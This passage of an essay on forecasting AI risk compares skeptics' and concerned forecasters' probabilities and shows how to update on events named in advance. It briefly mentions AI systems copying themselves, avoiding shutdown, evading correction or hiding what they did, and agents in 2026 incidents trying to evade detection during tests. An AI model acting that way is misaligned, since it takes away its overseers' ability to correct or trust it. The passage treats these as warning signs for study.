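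The two groups hardly differed on capability. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The skeptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

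The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Such harm included extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. One skeptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent, since both were "too damn high". The 22 participants were chosen for their disagreement and cannot represent everyone else, but their answers show that people can give a very low estimate for this century and still be seriously concerned.

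Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027* in *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion inside a company. The agreement is partly conditional, because the two sides still expect very different things in the next few years. But both support transparency rules and outside audits, which can be introduced before they agree on when strong AGI will arrive.

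Skeptics' timelines have also become shorter. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in an April 2025 essay that "long" timelines had become remarkably short. The term once meant that human-level AI was many decades away, if it ever came. By 2025 it meant ten or twenty years, and LeCun was talking about several years, if not a decade. Someone who gives general AI only a 5 percent chance within ten years is therefore more skeptical than several of the best-known skeptics, and ought to be able to explain why.

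### Observations to name in advance

The forecasters in the 2023 project also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was METR or a similar group concluding that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would count as evidence.

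Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much such an event might matter. A skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and gives the event a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37 percent, and if it does not, the estimate falls to 0.41 percent. The two outcomes have to average out to the original 1 percent:

$$0.2 \times 3.37 + 0.8 \times 0.41 \approx 1$$

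So a skeptic who would worry more after bad news should worry slightly less each year that it fails to arrive. Writing the event down beforehand makes it harder to explain away later, as Caplan was tempted to do when GPT-4 passed his exam. Here are some events that would count against common skeptical beliefs:

| Observation | Belief it should weaken |
|---|---|
| Independent experts accept open-ended research that AI planned, carried out and interpreted | General AI is unlikely within ten years |
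| In ordinary use, a model knowingly evades correction or hides what it has done | A capable system would be easy to control |
| An AI-driven attack cuts off power or hospital care across a region for days | Institutions can absorb the misuse of AI |
| Labour's share of national income falls steadily while AI's share grows | People will keep their influence over the economy |

If a skeptic's two estimates rose from 5 percent each to 20 and 10 percent, their product would rise from 0.25 to 2 percent. That eightfold increase should change how a funder divides its money, and perhaps which problem a doctoral student picks.

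Skeptics should decide now whether an AI's behavior during a test counts as evidence that would change their minds. Bengio says that agents in some of the 2026 incidents tried to evade detection, but they did so during tests, and Anthropic found no such attempts in its own four cases. Their opponents can also say what would change their minds. The concerned forecasters said they would worry less if AI kept improving until 2030 and nobody found that it could copy itself and avoid shutdown.
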